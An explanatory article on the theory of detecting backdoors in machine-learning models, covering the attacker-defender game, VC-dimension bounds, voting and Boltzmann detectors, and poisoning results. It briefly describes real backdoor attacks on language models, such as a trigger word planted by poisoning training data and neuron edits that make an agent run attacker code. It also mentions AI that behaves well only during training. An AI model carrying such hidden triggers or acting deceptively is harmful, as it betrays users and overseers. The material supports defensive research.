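# When learnability protects against backdoors: function classes, relearned references and white-box inspection

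## The backdoor detection game and what it means to learn a function class

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger, but normally on almost all other inputs. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute built a simple one by adding documents to the training text of several language models. In each document, the word SUDO, in angle brackets, came just before a run of random word fragments. The trained models wrote gibberish when a prompt contained that trigger and ordinary text otherwise. The researchers needed only 250 such documents, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion.

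An attacker with access to a finished model can edit the model itself without changing the training data. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack named Lazarus, in which Microsoft researchers rewrote fewer than ten rarely active neurons. In one example, a change of date could set off the backdoor, and an AI agent would download and run the attacker's code during a routine task. Other AI agents could find such edits when the researchers asked them to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt, and that reliable detection requires comparing the model with its original weights.

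Often the defender doesn't have the original function without the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm plants a backdoor that turns any refusal into an approval when an applicant changes a few low-order digits of the requested amount, and then sells that service to applicants. The bank has no reason to trust the firm, but it has no other classifier to compare with the one it received. Testing on held-out customer records won't reveal the backdoor, because inputs with the right digits are too rare to turn up.

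A defender in the bank's position can try to make the missing reference. The defender runs the suspect function on random inputs and learns a new function of the same kind from the outputs. The defender then runs this relearned reference and the suspect function on the input in question, and flags the input as a likely trigger if the two outputs differ.

This may work because the attacker had to leave the function unchanged on nearly all inputs to avoid detection by ordinary tests. A moderate number of random inputs will therefore probably include none of the altered ones, so the learner will see only the original function's outputs. Whether that many inputs are enough to learn from, and whether the learning can be done in a reasonable time, depends on the kind of function. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) made this dependence precise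 with a game between an attacker and a defender.

### Functions, samples and learning

In the game, every model is a function that takes a string of n bits and returns 0 or 1. A language model returns far more than one bit, but according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the restriction matters little because one can read a model's output one bit at a time.

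A *function class* is a set of such functions, each with a written description, such as a formula, a circuit or a list of weights. Suppose the bank's rule depends only on an applicant's income, a whole number written as a string of bits, and approves the loan (returns 1) if the income is at least some threshold t. Each t gives one function, and t is its description. These threshold functions form a very small class.

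A *labelled sample* is a list of inputs together with the function's value on each. If incomes are in thousands, the sample (31, 0), (48, 0), (55, 1), (90, 1) shows that the threshold is above 48 and at most 55. The inputs are drawn independently at random from some probability distribution D, which for the bank would be the distribution of applicants' incomes. An *example oracle* returns one random input from D and the function's value on it each time it is called.

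In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed what is now the usual standard for learning a class from such samples, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. The algorithm receives a small error parameter α and a small confidence parameter β, and may call the example oracle for an unknown function f in the class. With probability at least 1 − β (the "probably"), it must produce a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most a fraction α of inputs from D (the "approximately correct"). This must hold for every f in the class and every distribution D. The hypothesis must be quick to compute but need not belong to the class. If the algorithm always finishes in time polynomial in n, 1/α and 1/β, the class is *efficiently* PAC learnable.

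Threshold functions are easy to learn. The learner can use the smallest sampled income labelled 1 as its threshold. It then makes mistakes only on incomes between the true threshold and the one it picked. More than 5% of applicants can fall in that range only if all m sampled incomes missed a range, starting at the true threshold, that holds at least 5% of applicants. The chance of this is at most 0.95 to the power m, which is below 5% when m is 59. So 59 labelled incomes are enough to be 95% sure of a rule that is 95% right, whatever the distribution of incomes.

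The number of samples needed to learn a class depends on its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class produces that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold function can give any single income either label, but none can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. If the bank instead approved incomes inside some interval, the dimension would be 2, because no interval contains the lowest and highest of three incomes but not the middle one. The class of all functions on n-bit strings shatters the set of all 2^n inputs, so its VC dimension is 2^n, and a learner can infer nothing from the labels of some inputs about the labels of the rest.

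For a class of VC dimension d, a learner with unlimited time needs at most about (d log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α samples, up to a constant factor. Shattering d inputs takes at least 2^d different functions, and a class whose descriptions are R bits long contains at most 2^R functions, so d is at most R. A learner with enough time can therefore learn any class with reasonably short descriptions from a reasonable number of samples. For some of these classes, though, there is good reason to think that no learner can do so quickly.

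### What the defender can see

A defender with *black-box* access can submit inputs to the suspect function and read off the outputs, and can do nothing else. Theorists call each such request a membership query. A defender with *white-box* access holds the function's complete description, such as the architecture and all the weights of a neural network. (In much of the security literature the same two words describe how much the attacker knows. Goldwasser and colleagues use them for the person looking for the backdoor, and so does the theory that grew from their work.)

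White-box access includes black-box access, since anyone who has a function's description can run it on any input. How much more it provides varies. For example, suppose a function on 20-bit strings returns 1 on one secret string and 0 on the other 1,048,575. A defender who can only query the function will need around half a million tries, on average, to find the secret string. A defender with the description may be able to read the string directly from it, unless the attacker has written the description to hide it.

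In *static detection*, the defender receives a function and must say whether it has a backdoor. In *runtime detection*, which the Alignment Research Center calls dynamic detection, the defender receives a function and one input, and must say whether that input is a trigger for that function. Christiano and colleagues chose runtime detection because Goldwasser and colleagues had shown that some backdoors are statically undetectable.

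For many purposes, the runtime question matters most. The bank can tolerate a tampered classifier if it can stop each doctored application as it comes in, so it doesn't need to determine whether the classifier is clean. However, it has to check every application, and the check has to come after the attacker's last change to the model. Christiano and colleagues note that runtime detection is enough when the attacker has only one opportunity to modify the model, because it is much like letting the defender make a further change afterwards.

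### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues define the game (Definition 3.1) for a fixed function class and a small number ε. We can imagine that a referee makes the random choices.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's detection method, picks a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker looks at x* and picks a backdoored function f* from the same class.
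4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads, the defender receives f together with a fresh random input x from D. On tails, the defender receives f* together with the trigger x*.
5. The defender answers "accept" or "reject".

The backdoored function has to satisfy two conditions, and if it does, Christiano and colleagues call it *ε-valid*:

- f*(x) ≠ f(x) with probability at most ε, for x drawn at random from D;
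- f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The attacker may change the function on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, and must change it on the trigger. The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. A defender who holds the backdoored function also wins if f* is not ε-valid, even without rejecting it.

The defender has white-box access to the function that arrives, which we call f′, whichever it is. The defender gets the description of f′, the input x′, the value f′(x′), an example oracle for f′ and D, and the numbers ε and δ. The class is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Tossing a coin wins half the time, so the interesting question is when δ can be brought close to zero.

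So far, the defender's computing time is unlimited. For a class to be *efficiently defendable*, the method must also run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ, and it only has to work when ε is smaller than some fixed inverse polynomial in those two quantities. This restriction on ε is necessary because a large ε lets the attacker change the function on many inputs, and outside trivial cases no method, however slow, works for every ε. ε therefore plays a different role from the learner's error parameter α. The learner has to meet whatever α it is given, whereas ε limits the attacker, so the defender would like it to be as small as possible.

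The requirement that f* come from the same class as f can severely limit the attacker. In the bank example, suppose incomes are spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999, the true threshold is 50,000, and ε is 0.001, so the attacker may change the verdict on at most 100 incomes. Suppose the referee draws 72,310 as the trigger. The original function approves that applicant, so the backdoored one must refuse. Refusing 72,310 and otherwise keeping the old rule would change only one verdict, but the resulting rule is not a threshold function. The attacker has to move the threshold above 72,310, which changes the verdict on more than 22,000 incomes, far more than the 100 allowed for a valid backdoor.

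The attacker has a legal move only if the trigger falls within about 100 of the threshold, which covers 200 of the 100,000 incomes. A defender who accepts everything without looking loses only when the coin lands tails and the trigger is one of those 200, and so wins 99.9% of the time.

If the class contains every function, the attacker can choose f by tossing a coin for each input. Given any trigger x*, the attacker flips f(x*) and leaves the other values unchanged. The result is still a random function, so the defender sees the same distribution with or without the backdoor and can only guess.

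### Why the trigger is random, and why it comes after f

The random draw in step 2 greatly helps the defender, since real attackers choose their triggers, as the Microsoft researchers chose a date. Christiano and colleagues included it because the game would otherwise be too easy for the attacker.

Suppose the attacker could choose the trigger as well as both functions. Then the attacker looks for two functions in the class that agree almost everywhere, and takes as trigger an input on which they differ. Nothing about the pair marks one function as the original and the other as the tampered copy; the attacker could just as well have cast them the other way round. In general, the Alignment Research Center's researchers conclude, a defender could do no better than chance. ("In general" matters. The threshold class survives even this attacker, because a trigger would have to lie very close to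 the suspect's threshold, ordinary incomes seldom do, and so the defender can afford to reject everything in that narrow band.)

The game needs something to break the symmetry between f and f*. The researchers are most interested in an AI system that behaves well only during training. In that case, the difference would lie in the system's internal reasoning, which is hard to define. They use the random trigger as a stand-in for this difference and acknowledge that it is a simple one.

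The trigger must be random, and the attacker must also commit to f *before* seeing it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate what goes wrong otherwise with the class of *indicator functions*, which contains one function for each n-bit string a, returning 1 on a and 0 on every other string. The class has VC dimension 1, because its functions can give any single string either label, but none of them returns 1 on two different strings. By this measure, which governs learning, the class is as simple as the thresholds.

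Let D be uniform over the 2^n strings, and let the attacker see x* before choosing anything. The attacker takes the indicator of x* as the "original" f and the indicator of a different, randomly picked string b as f*. The two functions differ only on x* and b, so f* is ε-valid whenever ε is at least 2/2^n, which is about two in a million for 20-bit strings.

On heads, the defender sees the indicator of one random string, together with a second, independent random string. On tails, the defender sees the indicator of b together with x*, which are also two independent random strings. (If b happens to equal x*, the attacker keeps the indicator of x* as f* and uses the indicator of a different string as f, which makes the match exact.) The two cases have identical distributions, so no detector can win more than half the time, even with unlimited computing power.

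Here the attacker has removed a backdoor. The original function returned 1 at x* and 0 everywhere else, and the tampering changed that 1 to a 0. Relearning would not help, because a defender who learned a reference from random samples would almost surely see only 0s and conclude that the function returns 0 everywhere. The suspect function also returns 0 on x*, so the defender accepts that output even though the original returned 1.

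Backdoors in the same class become easy to detect when the steps are in their proper order. The attacker must then choose f, the indicator of some string a, before knowing the trigger x*, so x* differs from a except with probability 1/2^n. When they differ, f returns 0 on x*, and the backdoored function must return 1 there. The only such function in the class is the indicator of x*, so the attacker must use it. An honest function returns 1 on x* with probability only 1/2^n, so the defender can use the rule "reject if the output is 1" and win with probability 1 − 1/2^n.

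The relearned reference also detects the backdoor, with no special knowledge of indicator functions. The defender draws 1,000 random 20-bit strings. The chance that x* is among them is about one in a thousand, so the labels are almost certainly all 0, and the natural hypothesis is the function that returns 0 everywhere. This reference returns 0 on x* and the suspect returns 1, so the defender flags the input.

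### The suspect function supplies the labels

The defender in this game never sees a value of f that is known to be genuine. The example oracle labels its samples using f′, the function under suspicion, so if the attacker has tampered with f′, the labels reflect the tampering. A white-box defender could compute these labels from the description of f′, so the oracle helps only by supplying typical inputs from D. The attacker chose D, and the defender has no other information about it.

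The defence therefore depends on how rarely the two functions differ. If f* is ε-valid, a sample of m inputs contains a wrong label with probability at most mε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 1,000, that probability is at most 1 in 1,000. With m = 1,000,000, the bound is 1, so it is uninformative.

More data is therefore not always better for this defender, which is unusual in learning. With too few samples, the learned reference is too crude to trust on x*, but with too many, the learner may also pick up the altered values. If it reconstructed f* exactly, it would return the attacker's value on the trigger, and the comparison would show no disagreement. The defender needs a class simple enough that the learner reaches a good reference before it picks up the altered values.

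Other models of defence are more favourable to the defender on this point. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) lets the attacker corrupt only a limited fraction of an otherwise clean training set, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives some of its defenders labelled samples from the true population. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) goes further and gives the defender inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers.

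## Function classes of small VC dimension: relearn the function and take a vote

When a defender has unlimited computing time, learning is limited only by the number of samples it needs, so the defender's success depends almost entirely on the VC dimension d of the function class. The defender can win the backdoor detection game almost every time if ε is far below 1/d, but if ε is 1/d or more, a suitable attacker can keep any detector close to random guessing. Christiano and colleagues proved both results in Theorem 4.1. Their detector relearns the function many times from small samples and takes a majority vote.

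The defender needs the vote only because the labels come from the suspect function. With clean labels, a single large sample would do.

### One large sample is enough when the labels are clean

Suppose the bank has an archive of m − 1 random applications, with the decisions that the original classifier made on them before anyone could tamper with it. A new application x′ arrives, along with the suspect classifier's decision f′(x′). The defender wants to predict the original classifier's decision on x′.

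*Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1994) gives a method for such predictions that errs on a random input with probability at most d/m. The predictor adds x′ to the archived inputs, making m in total, and lists every labelling of them that some function in the class produces. It then forms the *one-inclusion graph* by drawing a line between any two labellings that differ on exactly one input.

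The m − 1 known labels leave only one or two labellings possible. If one remains, it gives the label of x′. If two remain, they differ only on x′, so a line joins them. The predictor has already put an arrow on every line, without looking at any labels or at which input is the new one, and it picks the labelling that the arrow on this line points to.

To count the mistakes, suppose we hide the label of each of the m inputs in turn. The predictor errs on an input exactly when an arrow for that input leads away from the true labelling, so the number of mistakes is the number of arrows leaving the true labelling. In a class of VC dimension d, the graph and every part of it have at most d times as many lines as labellings. By a standard result about graphs, we can then place the arrows so that at most d of them leave any labelling, which means at most d of the m inputs would cause a mistake.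 Since all m inputs are independent draws from D, x′ is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance of a mistake is at most d/m.

For the bank's threshold functions, four incomes in ascending order have five possible labellings: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. These form a chain, and if every arrow points towards the labelling with fewer 1s, at most one arrow leaves each labelling. The resulting predictor uses the smallest sampled income labelled 1 as its threshold, which is the learning rule from the previous section. It errs on at most one of the four incomes, as the bound requires for d = 1.

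Li, Long and Srinivasan showed in *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning* that the bound is within a factor 1 + o(1) of the best possible, so no other method can do much better in general. The bound is on the average over samples, which is all that the detector needs. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted a conjecture that the method is also always optimal for guarantees that hold with high probability.

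The defender compares the prediction with f′(x′) and rejects if they differ. On heads, the suspect is the original function, and the defender loses only if the prediction is wrong, with probability at most d/m. On tails, the input is the trigger x*, which the referee also drew at random from D. The archive contains only the original's decisions, so the prediction is again wrong with probability at most d/m. A correct prediction differs from f*(x*), so the defender rejects. The defender therefore wins with probability at least 1 − d/m. For a class of VC dimension 100, an archive of 9,999 decisions gives the defender a 99% chance of winning.

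This argument does not depend on ε. The attacker could have changed the function on half of all inputs without affecting the archive, and a larger archive always helps.

The argument needs a random trigger because d/m is an average over inputs, and the mistakes may all fall in a predictable place. If incomes are spread evenly over 0 to 99,999, the true threshold is 50,000 and the archive holds 9,999 decisions, the predictor errs on a random applicant with probability at most 1 in 10,000. But it errs on an applicant who earns exactly 50,000 unless the archive contains that income (a chance of about 10%). An attacker who can choose this applicant as the trigger raises the threshold to 50,001. The suspect then refuses the applicant, the predictor usually predicts a refusal too, and the defender accepts.

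As before, a defender of the threshold class could reject every income close to the suspect's threshold, but for the indicator functions even clean labels don't help against such an attacker. (A later section describes defences for attacker-chosen triggers.)

### The trouble with learning from the suspect

The actual game has no archive, and the suspect function labels the samples, so taking too many samples can cause errors, as can taking too few. With m − 1 samples, the predictor errs with probability up to d/m even if every label agrees with f. On tails, at least one label may also disagree with f, with probability up to (m − 1)ε.

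With a single sample, the defender loses with probability at most d/m on heads and at most d/m + (m − 1)ε on tails, which averages to at most d/m + (m − 1)ε/2. This bound is smallest, at about √(2dε), when m is about √(2d/ε). For d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, the defender should draw about 4,500 examples, and then wins with probability at least about 95.5%.

This bound on losses is respectable, but cutting ε by a factor of 100 reduces it by a factor of only 10. Repeating the prediction with fresh samples gives a better bound, because repetition affects the two sources of error differently.

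Whether a sample includes an altered input is a matter of chance, and the samples are independent, so the proportion of contaminated samples in a large collection will be close to its average. If each sample has at most a 20% chance of contamination, a large collection will almost never have a quarter or more contaminated. But x′ is equally hard in every repetition. If it lies right beside the threshold, most of the predictions may be wrong together, however many there are. Voting therefore nearly eliminates the losses from contamination but can't remove the losses from hard inputs, which are rare as long as each sample is fairly large.

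So the defender can afford far larger samples than before, since a substantial risk of contamination in each one no longer matters.

### The vote wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε

The detector of Christiano and colleagues works as follows.

1. Let m be the whole number that is greater than 1/(5ε) and at most 1/(5ε) + 1.
2. Draw m − 1 fresh samples labelled by f′, and use the one-inclusion predictor to guess the original's value on x′.
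3. Repeat the second step r times.
4. Reject if more than half of the r predictions differ from f′(x′), and otherwise accept.

Suppose first that the coin lands heads, so the suspect is f and the input is random. Each prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m, so the expected proportion of wrong predictions is at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a is at least b with probability at most a/b. The probability that more than half of the predictions are wrong is therefore at most 2d/m.

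On tails, we can assume that f* is ε-valid, because otherwise the defender wins anyway. A prediction can fail to equal f(x*) in two ways:

- the sample contains an input on which f and f* disagree;
- the predictor would have erred on x* even if f had labelled the whole sample.

The defender loses only if at least half of the predictions are wrong. In that case, at least a quarter of all predictions must have failed in the first way, or at least a quarter in the second.

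The second way a prediction can fail is the same as in the clean-label case. The referee drew x* at random, so each prediction fails this way with probability at most d/m. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least a quarter of them fail this way is at most 4d/m.

For the first way, the choice of m makes the contamination risk (m − 1)ε at most 1/5 for each sample. If a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated, the contaminated fraction exceeds its expected value by at least 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. Because the samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of this by exp(−2r/20²) = exp(−r/200). The defender can make this bound as small as they like by taking more votes.

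Averaging over the two sides of the coin, the defender loses with probability at most 3d/m, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), 3d/m is less than 15dε. With a large enough r, the detector therefore wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. (If this is below one half, the defender can toss a coin instead.)

With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵ again, m is 20,001, so each vote uses 20,000 samples and has a contamination risk of at most 0.2. The predictor's own error is at most about 0.5%. With 2,000 votes, the term exp(−r/200) is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. The defender loses at most about 1% of games on heads and 2% on tails, so the overall guarantee is 98.5%.

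The 2,000 votes use 40 million samples in total, and on tails up to about 400 of those samples will have values altered by the attacker. A single learner given all 40 million would have more than enough data to learn f* instead of f. When the samples are split among 2,000 separate learners, the wrong labels can spoil at most one vote each, which is far fewer votes than the attacker needs to overturn the majority on an ordinary input.

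The Alignment Research Center calls the procedure "distillation plus ensembling" and describes it as a kind of regularisation. When ε is small compared with 1/d, any function that differs from f on the trigger and almost nowhere else must be an unusual member of the class. Relearning from a moderate sample gives a more normal function that behaves much like the suspect one but lacks its odd behaviour at the trigger.

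### No detector can do much better

The second half of Theorem 4.1 is that no detector can win with probability above max(1/2, 1 − (d − 1)ε/2) against every attacker. This holds for every class of VC dimension d, no matter how much computing time or how many samples the defender uses.

By definition, the class shatters some set S of d inputs. The attacker picks one of them, s, as a safe input, gives each of the other d − 1 inputs probability ε, and gives s the rest. (If (d − 1)ε > 1, each of the other inputs gets probability 1/(d − 1) and s gets 0.) For every labelling of S that gives s a 0, the attacker fixes one function in the class that produces it, then chooses f at random from these functions.

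If the trigger x* is one of the d − 1 rare inputs, the attacker switches to a function whose labels differ from f's only on x*. Such a function exists because the class shatters S, and it is a valid backdoor because x* has probability at most ε. If the trigger is s, the attacker submits f itself, which is not a valid backdoor, so the defender wins.

When the input is one of the rare ones, what the defender sees has the same distribution on heads and on tails. On heads, the defender sees a uniformly random labelling and an independent input. On tails, the attacker has flipped one label of a uniformly random labelling, and the result is still uniformly random and independent of the flipped position. The defender learns nothing more from the function's description, because the attacker fixed one description for each labelling before the game. The defender can therefore do no better than accept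 whenever the input is s and guess otherwise.

The input is a rare one with probability p = (d − 1)ε, so the defender wins with probability at most (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2. This bound is an average over the attacker's random choice of f, so for each detector there is some particular f on which it does no better.

For d = 100, the two halves of the theorem give the following range. The second column is the guarantee for a defender who relearns only once, using the best sample size.

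| ε | One sample wins at least | Vote wins at least | No detector can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 50% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 10⁻³ | 55.3% | 50% | 95.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 85.9% | 85% | 99.5% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 95.5% | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 98.6% | 99.85% | 99.995% |

The upper bound on the vote's losses is about 30 times the lower bound on unavoidable losses, so the gap is wide for moderate ε. At ε = 10⁻³, the theorem allows the defender's best success rate to be anywhere from 50% to 95%, and the guarantee for a single sample is slightly better than the one for the vote. But both of the theorem's bounds shrink in proportion to dε, whereas the single-sample bound shrinks only in proportion to √(dε). For small ε, therefore, no strategy has losses lower than the vote's by more than a constant factor, and the defender's success rate can approach 100% exactly when ε is negligible compared with 1/d.

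According to the Alignment Research Center, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with d equal to a billion, getting the same 98.5% would require an ε of 10⁻¹² and 200 billion labelled inputs for each of the 2,000 votes. These figures are probably far too pessimistic. The researchers note that VC bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, and that a defence which runs a real learning algorithm benefits whenever that algorithm beats the bounds.

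### The vote comes from work on poisoned training sets

Christiano and colleagues modelled their proof closely on one by Hanneke and colleagues, who were studying a different attack. In that attack, the learner has a fixed training set of n examples and must predict the label of one random test input. The attacker sees both the training set and the test input, and may replace up to a fraction η of the examples with anything. The learner is not told which input the attacker is targeting.

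The algorithm, Stable Partition and Vote, splits the training set into about 7ηn blocks, learns a separate function from each, and takes a majority vote. For example, suppose a bank has 700,000 old loan records, a fraudster can alter 100 of them (η = 1/7,000), and the class consists of income intervals, with d = 2. The algorithm makes 700 blocks of 1,000 records. The 100 altered records can lie in at most 100 blocks, whichever records the fraudster picks, so they can corrupt at most a seventh of the votes.

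If fewer than a sixth of the functions would have been wrong on the test input without tampering, then fewer than a third are wrong with it, and the majority is right. A function learned from 1,000 clean records errs with probability at most d/1,001, or about 0.2%. By Markov's inequality again, the probability that a sixth or more of the functions are wrong without tampering is at most six times that. In general the error is at most 42ηd, which is 1.2% in this example. Hanneke and colleagues also proved a lower bound proportional to ηd, so the VC dimension governs this problem as it does backdoor detection.

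The bank can also use the margin of the vote to certify that a decision is stable. If 650 of the 700 functions approve an applicant and 50 refuse, an attacker has to flip at least 300 votes to undo the majority, and each flip requires altering at least one record. The bank can therefore certify that altering 299 records or fewer would not have changed the decision. The certificate does not show that the decision is correct.

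(Hanneke and colleagues took the idea of partitioning and voting from Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, who had built on work by Levine and Feizi. Their own contribution was the sharper analysis.)

Christiano and colleagues could not simply cite the earlier theorem on poisoning, because backdoors differ from poisoning in two ways. A poisoner can alter only a fixed number of examples, so the learner can bound the number of spoiled blocks with certainty. In the backdoor game, the number of wrong labels is not limited in advance, so the defender has to rely on their rarity among random inputs. But the defender can draw fresh samples indefinitely and does not have to divide a fixed set into blocks.

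### When no function in the class fits

So far, the original function has belonged to the class, so some function in the class fits the clean labels perfectly. This is the *realisable* setting. In the *agnostic* setting, even the best function in the class makes some mistakes, and the learner aims to do nearly as well as that function. The learner's *excess error* is its error minus the best function's error.

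Hanneke and colleagues showed that targeted poisoning becomes much more dangerous here. They reduced the problem to a single input whose label is a coin toss. The attacker, who already knows the next toss, alters some of n earlier tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The learner sees the resulting n tosses and must predict the next one.

Suppose a learner sees a million tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads will almost always be within 2,000 of half a million. An attacker who alters slightly more than 2,000 tosses, or about 0.2% of the sample, can therefore choose which side has the majority and make the learner wrong nearly every time, whereas guessing without the data would be wrong only half the time.

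The same fate awaits every deterministic learner. Such a learner ought to predict heads if every toss was heads and tails if every toss was tails. As the coin's bias moves from one extreme to the other, the probability that the learner predicts heads changes continuously, so at some bias it is exactly one half. At that bias, nearly every sample is within a few multiples of √n changes of a sample that would produce the opposite prediction. (A learner who fails at one of the two extremes is wrong every time without any attack.)

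A randomised learner can avoid this by picking 500 of the million tosses at random and predicting the majority among those. If the attacker has altered 2,000 tosses, the sample contains only one altered toss on average. The number of heads among 500 fair tosses typically varies by about 11, so a shift of one rarely changes the majority. The attacker raises the error only from 50% to roughly 54%.

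*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that, when no function in the class has to fit the data perfectly, the smallest excess error a learner can guarantee is about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the VC dimension and η is the fraction of the training data that the attacker can corrupt. In the realisable setting, where some function in the class fits perfectly, the figure is about dη. If dη is 0.1%, √(dη) is about 3%, so the guarantee is much weaker without a perfect fit. More data doesn't reduce this error, because the attacker can corrupt more examples as the sample grows. The upper bound also has a large constant. It is 36√(dη) log(e/(dη)), which falls below 1 only when dη is less than about four millionths.

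Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a learner that uses its random bits in the right way does no worse when an attacker can see them, even though the learner is then effectively deterministic. The learner first computes the probability q that the original randomised method would answer 1. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is at most q.

Suppose the true label is 1 and the attacker can push q no lower than 0.46. Then the attack succeeds only if the random number is above 0.46. Seeing the number doesn't help the attacker change this, because the attacker had to choose the distribution of examples before the learner drew the number.

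These theorems are about poisoned training sets and do not automatically apply to backdoor detection. But a defender who relearns with a class that only approximates the original function has a related problem. The comparison will raise a false alarm on any input where the best approximation differs from the original, however good the learning is.

For a finite class, Chornomaz and colleagues' learner picks a function at random, giving each one a weight that falls exponentially with its number of errors on the sample. For an infinite class, it first selects a finite set of representative functions using a small random subsample. Altering a small fraction of the examples changes every weight only slightly, so it has little effect on the choice. Christiano and colleagues had already used nearly the same method against backdoors.

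### Sampling a function near the suspect

In the *Boltzmann strategy*, the defender draws a function h at random from the neighbourhood of the suspect f′ instead of relearning the function from samples. The defender accepts if h(x′) = f′(x′) and rejects otherwise. Christiano and colleagues compare this to squinting, because the defender knows that the suspect is close to the original overall but does not trust it on every input.

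The distance |h − f′| is the probability that h and f′ differ on a random input from D. The defender starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution P over the class, and draws h with probability proportional to P(h) exp(−m|h − f′|). A larger m makes the draws cluster more tightly around the suspect f′. The number m is comparable to a sample size, because the chance that h agrees with f′ on all of m random inputs is about exp(−m|h − f′|).

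If incomes are spread evenly over 0 to 99,999, the prior over the bank's thresholds is uniform and m = 1,000, a threshold's weight falls by a factor of e for every 100 between it and the suspect's threshold. If the suspect's threshold is 50,000, nearly all draws fall between 49,500 and 50,500. These draws agree with the suspect about an applicant who earns 72,310, and often disagree with it only about applicants whose incomes are very near 50,000.

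The neighbourhood has to be small enough for its functions to be accurate, and large enough that it hardly matters whether f or f* is at its centre. The second requirement is easy to check. If f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, then the distances from any h to f and to f* differ by at most ε. Replacing f with f* therefore changes the exponential weight of each h by a factor of at most exp(mε). The normalising sum of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of drawing any given h rises by a factor of at most exp(2mε).

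This holds for every h at once, so it also holds for the set of functions that are wrong on the trigger. Designing f* with full knowledge of x* lets the attacker raise the chance of a wrong draw by at most a factor of exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, this factor is e², or about 7.4.

The remaining step is to bound the probability that h disagrees with f on the trigger when f is at the centre. Because the trigger is a random input, this probability is the average distance between h and f. For a suitable prior, it is at most a constant times (d/m) log(m/d). The defender then wins with probability at least 1 − O(dε log(1/(dε))). This bound on the failure probability is larger than the vote's by a factor of log(1/(dε)), which is about 7 when dε is one in a thousand.

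The logarithm comes from how the weights treat wrong functions. In ordinary learning from clean labels, one contradicting sample eliminates a function. Under Boltzmann weights, a function at a small distance from f loses weight but is never eliminated. A class of VC dimension d can contain an enormous number of functions at about the same small distance, and together they can outweigh f. Christiano and colleagues give classes where this happens under any prior, so a better proof along these lines could not remove the logarithm.

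The prior also matters, because the draws will be inaccurate if it gives almost no weight to functions near f. To get a prior that works for every f, the defender can draw m random inputs, choose uniformly among the labellings that the class can produce on them, and take any function that fits the chosen labelling. With another prior, the defender can still check the draws by measuring how often they differ from the suspect on ordinary inputs. If they rarely differ and mε is small, the draws around the original are accurate too.

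Despite the weaker bound, Christiano and colleagues think that strategies of this kind are more promising against real backdoors. Their first reason is cost. The Boltzmann strategy needs a single draw, where the vote in the example above trains 2,000 functions. The defender may also be able to approximate the draw without training anything from scratch, for instance by adding random noise to the suspect network's weights. (The theorem does not cover this shortcut, since two networks with similar weights need not be close in the sense of |h − f′|.)

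Their other reasons are more tentative. An approximation that starts from the suspect's own weights might depend on how the suspect computes its answer, whereas relearning uses only the suspect's outputs. Because small changes at the centre have so little effect on the draws, the strategy also depends less on which function is treated as the original. It might then detect odd behaviour that was in f from the start, which relearning from the outputs of f is not designed to do.

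This last possibility matters for the AI systems that motivated the research, which might behave well only during training. Training a fresh model on such a system's outputs could reproduce whatever process made it deceptive. But the Alignment Research Center's researchers, in their account of the results, doubt that resampling would avoid the problem either, because many forms of regularisation may favour a deceptive model over an honest one.

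## Conjunctions and random functions: fast learning suffices for fast defence but is not necessary

The voting detector is too slow to use as it stands, because its one-inclusion predictor searches through the ways of directing a graph's edges, which takes exponential time. A bank that checks each loan application as it arrives needs a quick answer, so it matters which function classes a fast detector can defend.

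### What counts as a fast defence

Under Christiano and colleagues' Definition 5.1, an efficiently defendable class must have a detector that runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. For some fixed polynomial p, the detector must win with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below 1/p(n, 1/δ). The functions in the class must also have descriptions of polynomial length.

Some limit on ε is unavoidable. By Theorem 4.1, a defender who wants to lose at most a fraction δ of games needs ε to be at most about 2δ/(d − 1), where d is the VC dimension. For d = 100 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.002.

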